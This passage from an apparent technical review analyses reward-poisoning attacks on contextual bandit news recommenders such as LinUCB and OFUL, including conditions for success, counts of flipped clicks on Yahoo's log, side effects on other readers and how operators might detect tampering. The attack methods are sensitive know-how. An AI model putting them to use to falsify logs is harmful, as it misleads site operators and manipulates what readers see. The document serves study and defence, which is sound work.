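If an article has no overlap with $x$, then $V_a^{-1}x = x/\lambda$ and its bonus is $\alpha_a\|x\|/\sqrt{\lambda}$. LinUCB uses the same $\alpha$ for every article, so all articles without overlap have the same bonus $b$. The bonus condition becomes $b < b + \epsilon$, which is always true. A strong attack on LinUCB therefore fails exactly when the target and at least one rival have no overlap with the target context.

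Choosing a smaller margin doesn't help, because the two articles are tied and a weak attack needs a strict lead. The attacker might still gain from the tie. Li and colleagues let LinUCB break ties arbitrarily. If a site breaks them at random and the attacker pushes every other article below the tied pair, the target article appears on about half of the visits.

OFUL sets $\alpha$ separately for each article, using a confidence bound from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011):

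$$\alpha_a = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det V_a/\det(\lambda I)}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level of the rewards and $S$ is an upper bound on the length of the coefficient vector. The determinant of $V_a$ grows as more readers see the article, and $\alpha_a$ grows with it. Among articles without overlap, the one with more data about other readers therefore gets the larger bonus, although the log contains equally little information about how this reader would respond to either.

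A larger $\alpha_t$ can help the attacker's target article. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds $\alpha_r$, rival $r$ blocks the attack only when $\|x\|$ is less than $\epsilon\sqrt{\lambda}/(\alpha_t - \alpha_r)$. For longer vectors, the target leads this rival by the margin without tampering. If $\alpha_t$ is no larger than $\alpha_r$, the rival blocks the attack at every length.

### An example with four articles

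Ma and colleagues illustrated the theorem with OFUL, four articles and contexts of three numbers $(x, y, z)$. Each article has one past reader:

- Article 1: (1, 0, 0)
- Article 2: (0, −1, 1)
- Article 3: (0, 2, 0)
- Article 4, the target: (2, 0, 0)

Ma and colleagues set $\sigma$, $S$, $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ to 1 and $\delta$ to 0.05. A context has no overlap with the target only if $x = 0$, so every context that the attacker can't reach lies in the plane of $y$ and $z$. They plotted these infeasible regions, whose sizes are given by the formula for $\alpha_a$. Its four values are 3.585, 3.663, 3.757 and 3.757.

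Article 1 has no overlap with any context in the plane. Its $\alpha$ is 0.1715 below the target's, so it blocks the attack for every vector inside a disc of radius 1/0.1715 = 5.83 around the origin. Article 2 lacks overlap only on the line $y = z$, where it blocks the attack within 10.6 of the origin. Article 3 lacks overlap on the line $y = 0$. Its $\alpha$ equals the target's, so it blocks the attack along the whole line.

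Ma and colleagues then added one past reader to article 1, and after that one to the target:

| Data | Blocked by article 1 | Blocked by article 2 | Blocked by article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Disc of radius 5.83 | Segment of $y = z$, reaching 10.6 each way | Whole line $y = 0$ |
| Article 1 also shown to (0, 0, 0.5) | Segment of $z = 0$, reaching 7.77 each way | Unchanged | Unchanged |
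| Target also shown to (0, 1, 0) | Origin only | Origin only | Segment of $y = 0$, reaching 8.13 each way |

Adding the first extra reader reduces the region from a disc to a line segment, but the segment extends beyond the old disc. The new record raises article 1's $\alpha$ to 3.628, closer to the target's, so article 1 can block longer vectors in the one direction where it still lacks overlap. Some contexts therefore become harder to attack even though the region loses a dimension.

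This can't happen with LinUCB, because only the null spaces matter and adding a row to $X_a$ can't enlarge its null space. The infeasible region would start as the whole plane, shrink to three lines after the first addition, and end as the single line $y = 0$.

The margin of 1 also makes OFUL's regions look large. Their lengths are proportional to $\epsilon$, so with a margin of 0.001 the disc has a radius of only 0.00583. The line blocked by article 3 in the original data stays blocked however small the margin is, because the two articles are tied along that line.

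### Why more data puts more readers within reach

If, for each rival article, the context vectors of past readers shown either it or the target together span the whole space, changing the rewards can succeed for every context except the zero vector, for which every score is zero. Ma and colleagues expect real logs to be large enough for this. With Yahoo's data, it is enough that the site has shown the target article to one reader. Yahoo's reader vectors have no negative entries and always end in a 1, so that reader's vector has an inner product of at least 1 with the vector of any possible reader.

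This result is uncomfortable because sites normally collect more data to make their recommendations more reliable. If a site has no data about a kind of reader, an attacker has no records to falsify, but the site can't personalise for those readers either.

The theorem establishes only that a successful change exists, and that change may be unrealistic. Suppose the site has shown the target article once, to a reader with the vector (0.01, 1), and the attacker wants to reach students. The overlap is not zero, so the article passes the test. But with $\lambda = 1$ the record's weight is about 0.005, so raising the article's score by 0.1 would take 20 extra clicks on a single showing, which can produce at most one.

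### When every reward must be a click

Ma and colleagues assumed unbounded rewards to simplify the theory, and their proof relies on this assumption to make $k$ as large as necessary. Other researchers have found that limits on rewards matter. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023) points out that an earlier attack on UCB can require rewards other than 0 or 1. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied learners whose choices also affect what happens next. They proved that if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only the rewards of unwanted actions is certain to fail in some cases. Without that limit, changing rewards is sufficient.

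For clicks in a disjoint linear model, there is an exact test. It isn't part of the theorem of Ma and colleagues, but it follows from the weights in a few lines. The attacker gives the target article its highest possible score by writing 1 wherever a record's weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. For each rival, the attacker does the reverse. This gives

$$s_t^{\max} = b_t + \sum_i \max(p_{t,i}, 0), \qquad s_r^{\min} = b_r + \sum_i \min(p_{r,i}, 0).$$

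A strong attack on one target context exists if and only if

$$s_t^{\max} \ge s_r^{\min} + \epsilon \quad \text{for every rival } r.$$

If the inequality fails for some rival, no other choice of clicks can help, because the target is already as high as it can go and that rival is as low as it can go. If it holds for every rival, the attacker can make all these changes at once, since no two articles share a record.

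The extreme scores use only zeros and ones, so allowing rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't make any more attacks possible. If the relaxed program that Ma and colleagues used on the Yahoo data has no solution, no set of flipped clicks can work.

### How its bonus protects a new article

Both the test and the formulas for students and pensioners show that a new article can make an attack fail. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 2.358$, the margin is 0.001, and the site has shown the target article to 99 students. If the attacker records a click for every one of them, the target's estimated reward is 0.99 and its bonus is 0.236, for a total of 1.226. A rival that no student has seen has an estimated reward of 0 and a bonus of 2.358. The attacker can't lower the rival's total because it has no records to alter, so the attack fails.

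Even after students have seen the rival, the attacker can't push its score below its bonus:

| Students who have seen the rival | Rival's lowest possible score | Can the target (at most 1.226) win? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.358 | No |
| 1 | 1.667 | No |
| 2 | 1.361 | No |
| 3 | 1.179 | Yes |

If the rival has been shown three times, the attack is possible but conspicuous, because the target needs recorded clicks on at least 95 of its 99 showings even when the rival has none.

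More data on the target makes the attack harder here, because the target's exploration bonus shrinks while its estimated reward can't rise above 1. If 9,999 students have seen the target, its highest possible score is 1.023, and the rival must have been shown at least five times before the attacker can win. So when rewards are clicks, the claim that more data makes a bandit easier to attack holds for data on the rivals but can be false for data on the target. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar tension in bandits without context, where extra genuine records make averages harder to shift but also reduce exploration bonuses.

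Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a comparable threshold for several agents learning from a shared log. The attacker must separate the target action's confidence interval from those of the alternatives while keeping rewards within a fixed range. This is always possible when every combination of actions has enough records. By their formula, 24 records per combination are enough in a one-round game with 20 combinations, 95% confidence and a negligible margin. If a combination has no records, the attack can be impossible.

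How well a new article is protected depends heavily on $\alpha$, which a site may set lower than the formula does. In the example with 99 showings, an $\alpha$ below about 1.1 lets the attacker beat even a rival that nobody has seen. The rival's bonus would still make the attack conspicuous, because with $\alpha = 0.5$ the target needs 46 clicks from 99 students. Yahoo's vectors strengthen the protection somewhat, because the constant 1 makes them longer. With $\alpha = 2.358$, an unseen article's bonus is between 2.58 and 3.33, depending on how strongly the reader belongs to one cluster.

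Some recommenders don't give new articles this advantage. *Kairos* (2026) describes a news recommender that keeps one matrix for all articles and computes the bonus from how well past data cover an article's features. A new article that closely resembles old ones would therefore start with a small bonus.

The protection is also short-lived, because the high score that keeps the target article out makes LinUCB show the new one. In the example, three students are enough to end the protection if the site updates after every visit. If it updates once a day, the new article may be shown to students all day, so by the evening the attacker has plenty of records to alter. An attacker who can add records can end the protection without waiting, by making up three showings without a click. In the context-free bandit of Zeng and colleagues, an article without records has an infinite score, and even with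 records its bonus can stay high for longer than in LinUCB. With the noise level from their experiments, the bonus at the millionth round stays above 1, the highest possible click rate, until the article has 32 records.

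## How many clicks had to be altered in the experiments?

The feasibility theorem shows whether a successful change exists, but not how large it has to be. Ma and colleagues measured the size in two experiments, one on simulated rewards and one on real clicks from Yahoo's front page. On the Yahoo log, altering between 9 and 82 of 8,000 records was enough to put the lowest-ranked article first for a chosen kind of reader. Most records in a click log are non-clicks, so 82 invented clicks are a small share of the records but equal to about a third of the genuine clicks.

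### The simulated experiment

The simulated bandit had five arms, and each context was a vector of ten numbers. In each trial, Ma and colleagues drew every arm's true coefficients and 1,000 past contexts as random unit vectors. They computed each arm's reward in every context, with a noise level of 0.1, and then chose one arm per context for the log. An arm's chance of selection was proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ was its reward, so better arms appeared somewhat more often but every arm had plenty of records.

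Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials of the attack on OFUL, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and all of them succeeded. Each trial used a new random target context, and the target arm was the one with the lowest UCB score for that context. The attack margin was 0.001, and rewards could take any value.

The theorem predicts this success rate. With around 200 random contexts per arm, the past contexts of every arm overlap with any target context, so a successful change always exists. The experiment is more informative about the cost, which Ma and colleagues measured with the poisoning effort ratio:

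$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|y\|} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_a \|\Delta_a\|^2}{\sum_a \|y_a\|^2}}.$$

The ratio is the length of the vector of changes divided by the length of the vector of original rewards. Its median over the 100 trials was 0.26.

### What a ratio of 0.26 means

Ma and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs to manipulate only about 26% of the rewards, but this misreads their own measure, which compares the lengths of two vectors and doesn't count records. In a log of 100 rewards, all equal to 1, an attack that lowers every reward by 0.26 gives a ratio of 0.26. An attack that reduces seven rewards to 0 and leaves the other 93 alone alters only 7% of the records, but its ratio is $\sqrt{7}/10$, which is also about 0.26.

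With a squared cost, the simulated attack is much closer to the first case. In the five-arm trial tabulated earlier, the attack changed the rewards of three arms, and it changed nearly every record of those three, so it altered roughly 60% of the log. (The first version of the paper gives arm 5's score after the attack as 0.641 instead of 0.604. That must be an error, since arm 5 would then have beaten the target, arm 2.)

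A rough calculation with the weights $p_a$ shows that the individual changes were small. With 200 random contexts in ten dimensions, $X_a^\top X_a$ is close to $20I$ and $V_a$ to $21I$, so $\|p_a\|^2$ is about $20/21^2 = 0.045$. The three scores moved by 0.508, 0.355 and 0.214, and the squares add up to 0.43. Dividing by 0.045 gives about 9.5 for the squared length of the vector of changes, so its length is about 3.1. Over 600 records, that is a typical change of 0.13 per reward, not much more than the noise. The original rewards have a typical size of about 0.33, so their vector is about 10.5 long and the effort ratio is about 0.29, close to the median.

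Liu and Shroff used the same ratio for bandits without context and found much lower values. They also simulated five arms, 1,000 rounds and noise of 0.1, and made the worst arm the target. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials, with ratios below 10% for ε-greedy, below 2% for UCB and below 5% for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest.

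Part of the difference probably comes from how each team made its log. Liu and Shroff let the bandit collect its own data, so by the end it had mostly stopped picking the worst arm, which was the attacker's target. Because that arm had only a few records, changing each of them moved its average a lot. UCB also tends to even out the arms' scores, because it picks the arm with the highest score and each pick shrinks that arm's bonus. After 1,000 rounds, the attacker may have had only a small gap to close. Ma and colleagues drew their log almost evenly from all five arms, so the attacker had many more records to outweigh.

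### Twenty articles on one morning

For the second experiment, Ma and colleagues used R6A, a public Yahoo data set of about 46 million visits to the Today Module in the first ten days of May 2009. Their attack needs a fixed set of arms, so they used the 243,667 visits from 7:25 to 10:35 on 1 May, when the pool of 20 articles didn't change. They trained OFUL on the first 8,000 visits and kept 163,667 as test data.

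The experiment used three target contexts, chosen by how often they appeared in the test data: the most frequent vector, one of medium frequency and one that appeared once. Each target article was again the one with the lowest UCB score for that reader. The margin was still 0.001, but every altered reward now had to be 0 or 1, so the attack used the relaxation and threshold rounding described earlier.

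| Target context | Appearances in test data | Target article | Flipped rewards | Share of 8,000 records | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 8 | 82 | 1.0% | 0.572 |
| Middling | 106 | 3 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.189 |
| Least frequent | 1 | 8 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.275 |

All three attacks succeeded. Every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click, and the records of the other 19 articles did not change. The flipped records belonged to readers whose vectors closely resembled the target's.

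Two of the three attacks targeted article 8 on the same log, but the common reader profile took more than four times as many flips as the rarest one, probably because the estimate for a common profile draws on many similar readers, so each one affects it less. Rarity can't fully explain the differences, because the profile of middling rarity took the fewest flips. Its target was a different article, which may have started closer to the top.

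Most of the 82 flipped clicks must have come from readers whose vectors were similar to the target's but not identical. The most common vector made up 3.4% of test visits. If the training visits had the same mix and the site showed all articles equally often, only about 13 of the target article's training records came from readers with exactly that vector.

### Was the log 8,000 records long or 80,000?

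The visit counts in the paper don't add up. Subtracting 163,667 test visits from 243,667 leaves 80,000 visits for training, ten times the stated 8,000. If the true number were 80,000, the 82 flips would be 0.1% of the log instead of 1%.

The effort ratios settle the question. When every reward is 0 or 1, each flip adds 1 to the squared length of the change and each genuine click adds 1 to the squared length of the rewards. The effort ratio is therefore the square root of flips divided by genuine clicks, and

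$$\text{genuine clicks} = \frac{\text{flips}}{(\text{effort ratio})^2}.$$

The three attacks give 82/0.572² = 250.6, 9/0.189² = 252.0 and 19/0.275² = 251.2, so the training log must have contained about 251 clicks. That is a click rate of 3.1% in 8,000 records, and would be 0.3% in 80,000.

Only the first is believable. *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports an average click rate of 3.44% for randomly chosen articles on the same Yahoo data, with the middle half of the runs between 3.37% and 3.51%. The stated 8,000 is therefore almost certainly right, and either Ma and colleagues left 72,000 visits out of the experiment or the number of test visits is wrong. Neither affects the flip counts.

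At the average rate of that morning, 8,000 visits are about six minutes of logged traffic. Li and colleagues collected more than four million visits with randomly chosen articles on the same day. If a site learned from a log of that size and the attacker again had to alter 1% of it, the attack would take about 41,000 flips instead of 82. The attacker couldn't expect 82 flips to be enough for the larger log, but the required share might well be lower than 1%, because the estimates from 8,000 visits rest on a few hundred showings per article and are noisy, and noise widens the gap between the best and worst of 20 articles.

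### The flips compared with genuine clicks

Ma and colleagues describe the number of flips as small compared with the 8,000 records. They attribute the high effort ratios to a small denominator, since most of the original rewards are zero. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratios aren't misleading, because most of the information about which article is popular comes from the clicks, which make up only 3% of the records. For one target, the attack added 82 clicks to the original 251, an increase of 33%. For the other two targets, the increase was 3.6% and 7.6%.

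All of the extra clicks also went to a single article. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) confirms that Yahoo chose each displayed article in this data set uniformly at random from 20. The target article therefore had about 400 of the 8,000 showings, and would have had 12 or 13 genuine clicks at the average click rate. The 82 extra clicks raise its recorded click rate from roughly 3% to 24%, which anyone who looked at a table of click rates by article would notice.

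The attacks that alter fewer clicks would be harder to spot. Nineteen extra clicks raise the article's click rate by almost five percentage points, to about 8%, still far above average. Nine extra clicks raise it by just over two points. Chance alone moves the number of clicks on 400 showings by three or four either way, and some stories really are more popular, so an article with 21 or 22 clicks wouldn't suggest tampering. The most worrying of the three results is therefore the one for the middling profile, whose vector appeared in fewer than one test visit in 1,500.

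### Why fewer flips might have been enough

The counts of 82, 9 and 19 are upper bounds on the number of flips an attacker needs. Each number of flips was enough, but Ma and colleagues didn't rule out that fewer would work.

The rounding is one reason to expect that smaller sets exist. As in the example with students, records with equal weights cross the threshold together, and thresholds spaced 0.0001 apart can't always separate records with nearly equal weights. For the most and least frequent profiles, the chosen thresholds were 0.0449 and 0.0439, so a reward that had risen by a twentieth of a click could be rounded up to a whole click.

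When every change before rounding is smaller than half a click, a single rounding threshold can add clicks or erase them, but not both. The method would therefore miss the best attack if, for example, that attack added six clicks and erased two.

The rounding casts some doubt on the finding that only the target article's records change. In the simulated trial, which needed no rounding, the attack also lowered two rivals. Concentrating on the target makes sense when the pool is large, because an added click helps against all 19 rivals, while an erased click helps against only one. But the rounding may explain why the attack erased no clicks at all. For a single target context, the exact search described earlier would give the same counts or lower ones.

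### What the Yahoo test left out

All three attacks used the same log of 8,000 records, so we can't tell how much the number of altered clicks would vary with another morning's data. An attack succeeded if the target article had the highest computed score for the target context. Nobody tried to detect the tampering, and no reader saw an altered page, but Ma and colleagues did use the test visits to count how many other readers would get a different article.

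The experiments also left out the hourly turnover of articles in Yahoo's pool. *contextual* (2018), which presents a software package for testing bandits, counts 271 articles over the ten days of the data set. In normal operation, the target article could leave the pool soon after the attack, or a new article could arrive with a bonus too large for the target to beat, so an attacker would have to time the change as well as compute it.

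The experiments did not test the hybrid form of LinUCB, in which articles share coefficients. It would have been a natural case to try, because Yahoo's hybrid did best when data were scarce, as they were here, with 8,000 records for 20 articles. In the hybrid, a click added to the target article would also move the estimates for its rivals, perhaps in the same direction, so the attack could need more or fewer flips.

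The simulated attacker knew every record and every setting. An attacker with the wrong value for $\alpha$, or with only part of the log, would have to aim for a larger margin to be safe and so flip more rewards, but neither experiment measures how many more.

The experiment may have overstated how many clicks an attacker would need to alter in practice. Yahoo collected this log by showing articles at random, so the worst article had as many records as any other. A bandit that chose the articles itself would have shown the worst one much less often, and each false click would have counted for more. The same effect probably lowered Liu and Shroff's ratios.

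### Later experiments

Later researchers have mostly studied different versions of the problem instead of repeating the Yahoo test. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) no longer assume that the attacker has full knowledge. Their attacker observes which arm the algorithm picks in each context and uses those observations to build a substitute model for planning the attack. The attack caused more regret than earlier ones on three real data sets, including Yelp and MovieLens. However, it targets contexts while the algorithm is learning, so the results include no count of altered clicks to compare with the 82.

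An attacker can also change how rewards are computed from the log without altering the log itself. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) studied bandits that compare image generators using a fixed log of samples. The reward for each image comes from a scoring model whose weights are public, and the attacker alters those weights slightly before the bandit starts. When the scoring model is linear, the smallest successful change can again be found by solving a quadratic program. Computed changes to the weights succeeded almost every time, while random changes had little effect.

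Hosseini and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, the required change shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. With thousands of inputs, the attacker can find a direction that affects the logged samples as needed. The bandit has no reader contexts. A service that rewards its recommender with a model's estimate of user satisfaction has a scoring model to alter, unlike a site that counts raw clicks.

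Zeng and colleagues also used logs of zeros and ones, but their attacker added records instead of flipping existing entries. They tested the attack on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Ratings of four or more counted as 1, and lower ratings as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had the lowest nonzero share of positive ratings, 11 out of 669. The log began with five genuine records for each film. After the attack, a UCB bandit without contexts picked *Glitter* in every later round of every run.

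The film attack took far more tampering than the Yahoo attack. For ten films and a million rounds, the approximate formula gives about 124,000 invented records, two thirds of them favourable to the target film. The attacker can intervene only once, so the false records have to outweigh the genuine ratings that arrive over the rest of the million rounds, whereas the flips in the Yahoo log only had to be enough for one update.

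## What happens to other readers, and how long does the effect last?

Each attack on the Yahoo log targeted one reader vector but also changed which article readers with other vectors would see. Two of the three attacks changed the chosen article on more than half of all test visits. How long such changes last depends on how often the site updates its policy, and on whether the attacker inflated one article's record or damaged another's.

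### How one reader's click changes another reader's page

LinUCB scores an article using the same coefficients for every reader, so if altered clicks shift one of them, the article's score shifts for everyone who has the corresponding feature. For example, students encoded as (1, 0) and pensioners encoded as (0, 1) have no feature in common. But Yahoo's vectors all end in a constant 1, which would make the two groups (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and give them a shared feature.

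Suppose again that 99 students have seen article A and 20 clicked, that another 99 have seen article B and 10 clicked, and that no pensioner has seen either. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression splits the evidence equally between the student coefficient and the constant. An article with $c$ recorded clicks gets $c/199$ for each. A student's estimated reward is the sum of the two, and a pensioner's is the constant alone. The attacker then adds 11 clicks to B:

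| Estimated reward | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.201 | 0.101 | 0.211 |
| Pensioners | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.106 |

Within each group, both articles have the same exploration bonus, so the bandit recommends the one with the higher estimate. The attack switches the students from A to B, and the pensioners switch with them.

This spillover fades quickly once the site has data on pensioners themselves, so the readers most exposed to an attack on another group are those the site knows little about. If $n$ pensioners have seen an article, flipping a student's click moves the pensioners' estimate by $1/(3n+2)$ times as much as it moves the students'. The ratio is a half when $n$ is 0, a fifth when $n$ is 1, and 1/74 when $n$ is 24. If 24 pensioners have seen each article, and five clicked A and three clicked B, the attack on the students raises B's estimate for pensioners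 by only 0.0015. A leads by 0.082, so the pensioners still see A.

Sharing data between readers spreads the damage, but it also lets a bandit learn about one reader from another. In the live tests of their replay method, Li and colleagues ran a bandit that kept separate click rates for 18 groups defined by age and gender, so a click affected only the reader's own group. They also ran a more personalised model with one regression per article, in which each reader's clicks changed the estimates for other readers.

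### Measuring the spread

Ma and colleagues define the side-effect fraction as the share of contexts whose chosen arm changes because of the attack:

$$s = \int \mathbf{1}\bigl[a(x) \neq a'(x)\bigr]\,P(x)\,dx.$$

Here $a(x)$ is the arm chosen for context $x$ before the attack, $a'(x)$ is the arm chosen afterwards, and $P$ describes how common each context is. One can estimate $s$ by sampling contexts from $P$ and calculating the fraction for which the chosen arm changes. With 1,000 contexts, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

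An attack that changes the choice for a context $x$ makes the same change for $cx$, where $c$ is any positive number, so the affected contexts form rays from the origin. Multiplying $x$ by $c$ multiplies both the estimated reward $x^\top\hat\theta_a$ and the bonus $\alpha_a\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1}x}$ by $c$. All the scores change by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

Ma and colleagues call this result weak because it leaves the number of rays unknown. It is uninformative for Yahoo's readers because their vectors all end in 1, so no two different vectors lie on the same ray.

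In two dimensions, a ray is a direction, so the effect can be measured as a share of the circle. In one simulated attack with three arms, the target arm started with a score of −0.419 and the leading arm with 1.013. The attack turned the target arm's coefficient vector towards the target context and the leading arm's away from it, and did not change the third arm's. The chosen arm changed for 31.5% of directions, or about 113 degrees of the circle.

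Ma and colleagues then repeated the simulation with logs of 2,000 records and random unit vectors as contexts. In two dimensions, the median side-effect fraction showed no clear trend as the number of arms increased (0.249, 0.317 and 0.224). With five arms, it fell from 0.435 to 0.090 and then to 0.035 as the number of dimensions increased.

The attack affects other readers less in higher dimensions because most of their contexts are nearly perpendicular to the target context $x^*$. When past contexts are spread evenly, the attack that alters the data least moves each coefficient vector roughly along $x^*$, so the score of a reader with context $x$ changes in proportion to the inner product $x^\top x^*$. For random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the typical size of that product is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.10 in a hundred.

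### Half of Yahoo's readers

Yahoo's contexts have six dimensions, but two of the three attacks had larger side effects than any of the simulated medians:

| Target context | Test visits with that context | Flipped rewards | Side-effect fraction | Test visits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 0.539 | about 88,200 |
| Middling | 106 | 9 | 0.075 | about 12,300 |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 0.504 | about 82,500 |

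The last column is the fraction multiplied by the 163,667 test visits. In the third attack, 19 false clicks meant to affect a single visit changed the article recommended on about 82,000 others.

The feature vectors of Yahoo's readers are far more alike than random vectors are. Their entries are never negative and each vector includes a constant 1, so the angle between any two is at most 60 degrees. Random vectors in six dimensions are typically close to 90 degrees apart, and half of the pairs are further apart than that.

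The rarity of the third target is probably misleading too, because the count covers only exact matches of all six numbers. A vector that appears once may have thousands of near matches. The much smaller effect for the middling profile is harder to explain, though that attack promoted a different article.

### What an operator could notice

A large side effect makes an attack harder to hide, and Ma and colleagues suggest that defenders could use it to detect attacks. But the side-effect fraction compares the policy learned from the altered log with the policy the site would have learned from the genuine log, which the operator doesn't have. The operator can compare today's policy with yesterday's on the same sample of readers, but that difference also includes everything the bandit has legitimately learned in between.

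When the log is small, legitimate data alone can change the rankings a lot. With 20 articles of similar popularity and about 400 showings each, chance is enough to reshuffle the top places at every update. An alarm triggered by any large change would therefore go off often, even without an attack.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. The Yahoo attacks changed only the target article's records, so in the disjoint model only that article's score moved. Every reader whose recommended article changed must therefore have switched to or from the target. If half the audience moves overnight to a story that was near the bottom the day before, the shift is worth investigating, although breaking news can produce the same pattern.

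The attack on the middling profile would be much harder to detect, at 7.5% of visits. Ma and colleagues also warn that services with longer reader descriptions may get an even weaker signal, if the trend in the simulations holds in practice.

They leave open how an attacker might reduce the side effects on purpose. When rewards can take any value, the attacker could do so by adding constraints to the quadratic program. To keep another reader's recommendation unchanged, the attacker requires the recommended article to stay ahead of its rivals for that reader, which adds 19 linear constraints when there are 20 articles. The program remains easy to solve, but each protected profile can increase the number of altered clicks, and a protected profile too close to the target can make the attack impossible.

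### While the policy is frozen

Genuine clicks cannot change what the site shows until the next update. In the example without the constant, suppose the true click rates among students are 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B. If 1,000 students visit before the next update, the site gets about 100 clicks instead of 200.

The next regression includes the genuine results. After 1,000 showings under the frozen model, B has an estimated reward of 0.11 and a bonus of 0.07 with $\alpha = 2.358$. Its total score of 0.18 is below A's 0.436, so the system shows the students A again. To prolong the effect, the attacker has to alter the new log as well.

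A news story also stays active for between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls throughout that time, according to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014). If a site updates its recommendation model once a night, the effect of a single attack can last for much of a story's life.

### When genuine clicks correct the record

If the bandit updates after every view, the correction starts at once. Suppose the attacker has added 11 clicks to B. After $k$ more showings at the true click rate of 0.10, B's score for students is

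$$\frac{21 + 0.1k}{100 + k} + \frac{2.358}{\sqrt{100 + k}}.$$

A's score stays at 0.20 + 0.2358 = 0.4358 as long as nobody sees A.

| Further showings of B | Estimated reward | Bonus | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2358 | 0.4458 |
| 1 | 0.2089 | 0.2346 | 0.4435 |
| 2 | 0.2078 | 0.2335 | 0.4413 |
| 3 | 0.2068 | 0.2323 | 0.4391 |
| 4 | 0.2058 | 0.2312 | 0.4370 |
| 5 | 0.2048 | 0.2301 | 0.4349 |

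After five showings, B has fallen behind because both parts of its score drop. The false clicks make up a shrinking share of its record, and each showing reduces the bonus.

The actual number of showings varies because each student either clicks or doesn't. If none of the first four students clicks, which happens about 66% of the time, the lead ends after four showings. If the first student clicks, it lasts for at least seven.

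Now suppose the attacker instead erased 11 of A's clicks. A's score is 0.09 + 0.2358 = 0.3258. B's record is genuine, so its estimate stays at 0.10 and only its bonus shrinks. B falls behind when

$$0.10 + \frac{2.358}{\sqrt{100+k}} < 0.3258,$$

which requires $100 + k$ to exceed 109.05. B therefore keeps its lead for ten showings, twice as long as before.

The end of the first lead isn't the end of the effect. Once A is ahead, its own bonus shrinks with each showing and B gets occasional turns. Each showing lowers the score of the article shown, so the two scores stay nearly equal, and that fixes how the algorithm divides later visits between them. At the expected click rates, the next 1,000 student visits divide as follows:

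| | Showings of B | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84 | 192 |
| 11 clicks added to B | 186 | 181 |
| 11 clicks erased from A | 107 | 189 |
| Either attack, policy frozen throughout | 1,000 | 100 |

Updating after every view reduces the loss from about a hundred clicks to about ten, or to two for the second attack. Adding clicks to B does more harm in the long run than removing them from A, even though B's first lead is shorter. The false clicks stay in B's record, and only further showings of B dilute them. Hundreds of genuine showings quickly outweigh the clicks missing from A.

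### Why a suppressed article can stay down

That comparison depends on a generous exploration bonus. An inflated article corrects itself by being on the page, where readers fail to click on it. A suppressed article is off the page and collects no new evidence until its bonus brings it back. With a smaller $\alpha$, the wait grows quickly:

| $\alpha$ | B's first lead, 11 clicks added to B | B's first lead, 11 clicks erased from A |
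|---|---|---|
| 2.358 | 5 showings | 10 showings |
| 0.5 | 8 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 300 |
| 0 | 10 | No end |

The last entry assumes that B always gets exactly its expected clicks. In reality, there is a nearly four in five chance that a run of students who don't click will pull B's average below A's 9% at some point. If the attacker erases 15 clicks instead of 11, A's estimate is 5%, and the chance that B's average ever falls that low is roughly one in 5,000.

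Random exploration also brings back the suppressed article, but slowly. With 20 articles and random choices on 5% of visits, A appears about once in 400 visits. After losing 11 clicks, A must be shown 11 times to overtake B, which takes about 4,400 student visits.

The same asymmetry appears without any attacker. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average reward a bandit records for an arm tends to fall below the arm's true mean. This happens because an arm with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back down, while an arm with an unlucky start gets fewer trials and keeps its low average. The proof needs two conditions, which greedy, ε-greedy and a common form of UCB all meet. First, a higher average never makes the algorithm less likely to pick an arm, other things being equal. Second, when the algorithm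 doesn't pick an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks.

Their smallest example has three trials. A greedy algorithm shows each of two articles once and gives the third view to the one with the better result, with ties going to the first. If the true click rates are 20% and 10%, their formula gives average recorded rates of 19.2% and 6.4%. In a longer simulation with three arms, the bias on the best arm soon disappeared under UCB but levelled off below zero under the greedy rule, which sometimes permanently stopped choosing that arm after an unlucky start. An attacker who erases clicks deliberately creates such a start.

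### Why an offline test can favour the poisoned policy

Before switching to a new policy, a careful operator might test it on logged data with the replay method. Replay gives a fair estimate if the site picked the logged articles at random and the recorded rewards are genuine. If an attacker has altered the log, some rewards are false, and the resulting error favours the attacker because the false clicks that trained the policy also count as evidence that it works.

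Suppose the site had chosen between A and B at random for the 198 students, and the attacker then added 11 clicks to B. Replay scores each policy using only the showings that match its choice. The policy that shows B gets 21 clicks in 99 showings, or 21.2%, while the policy that shows A gets 20 in 99, or 20.2%. The poisoned policy therefore scores higher, although its true click rate is half that of the other.

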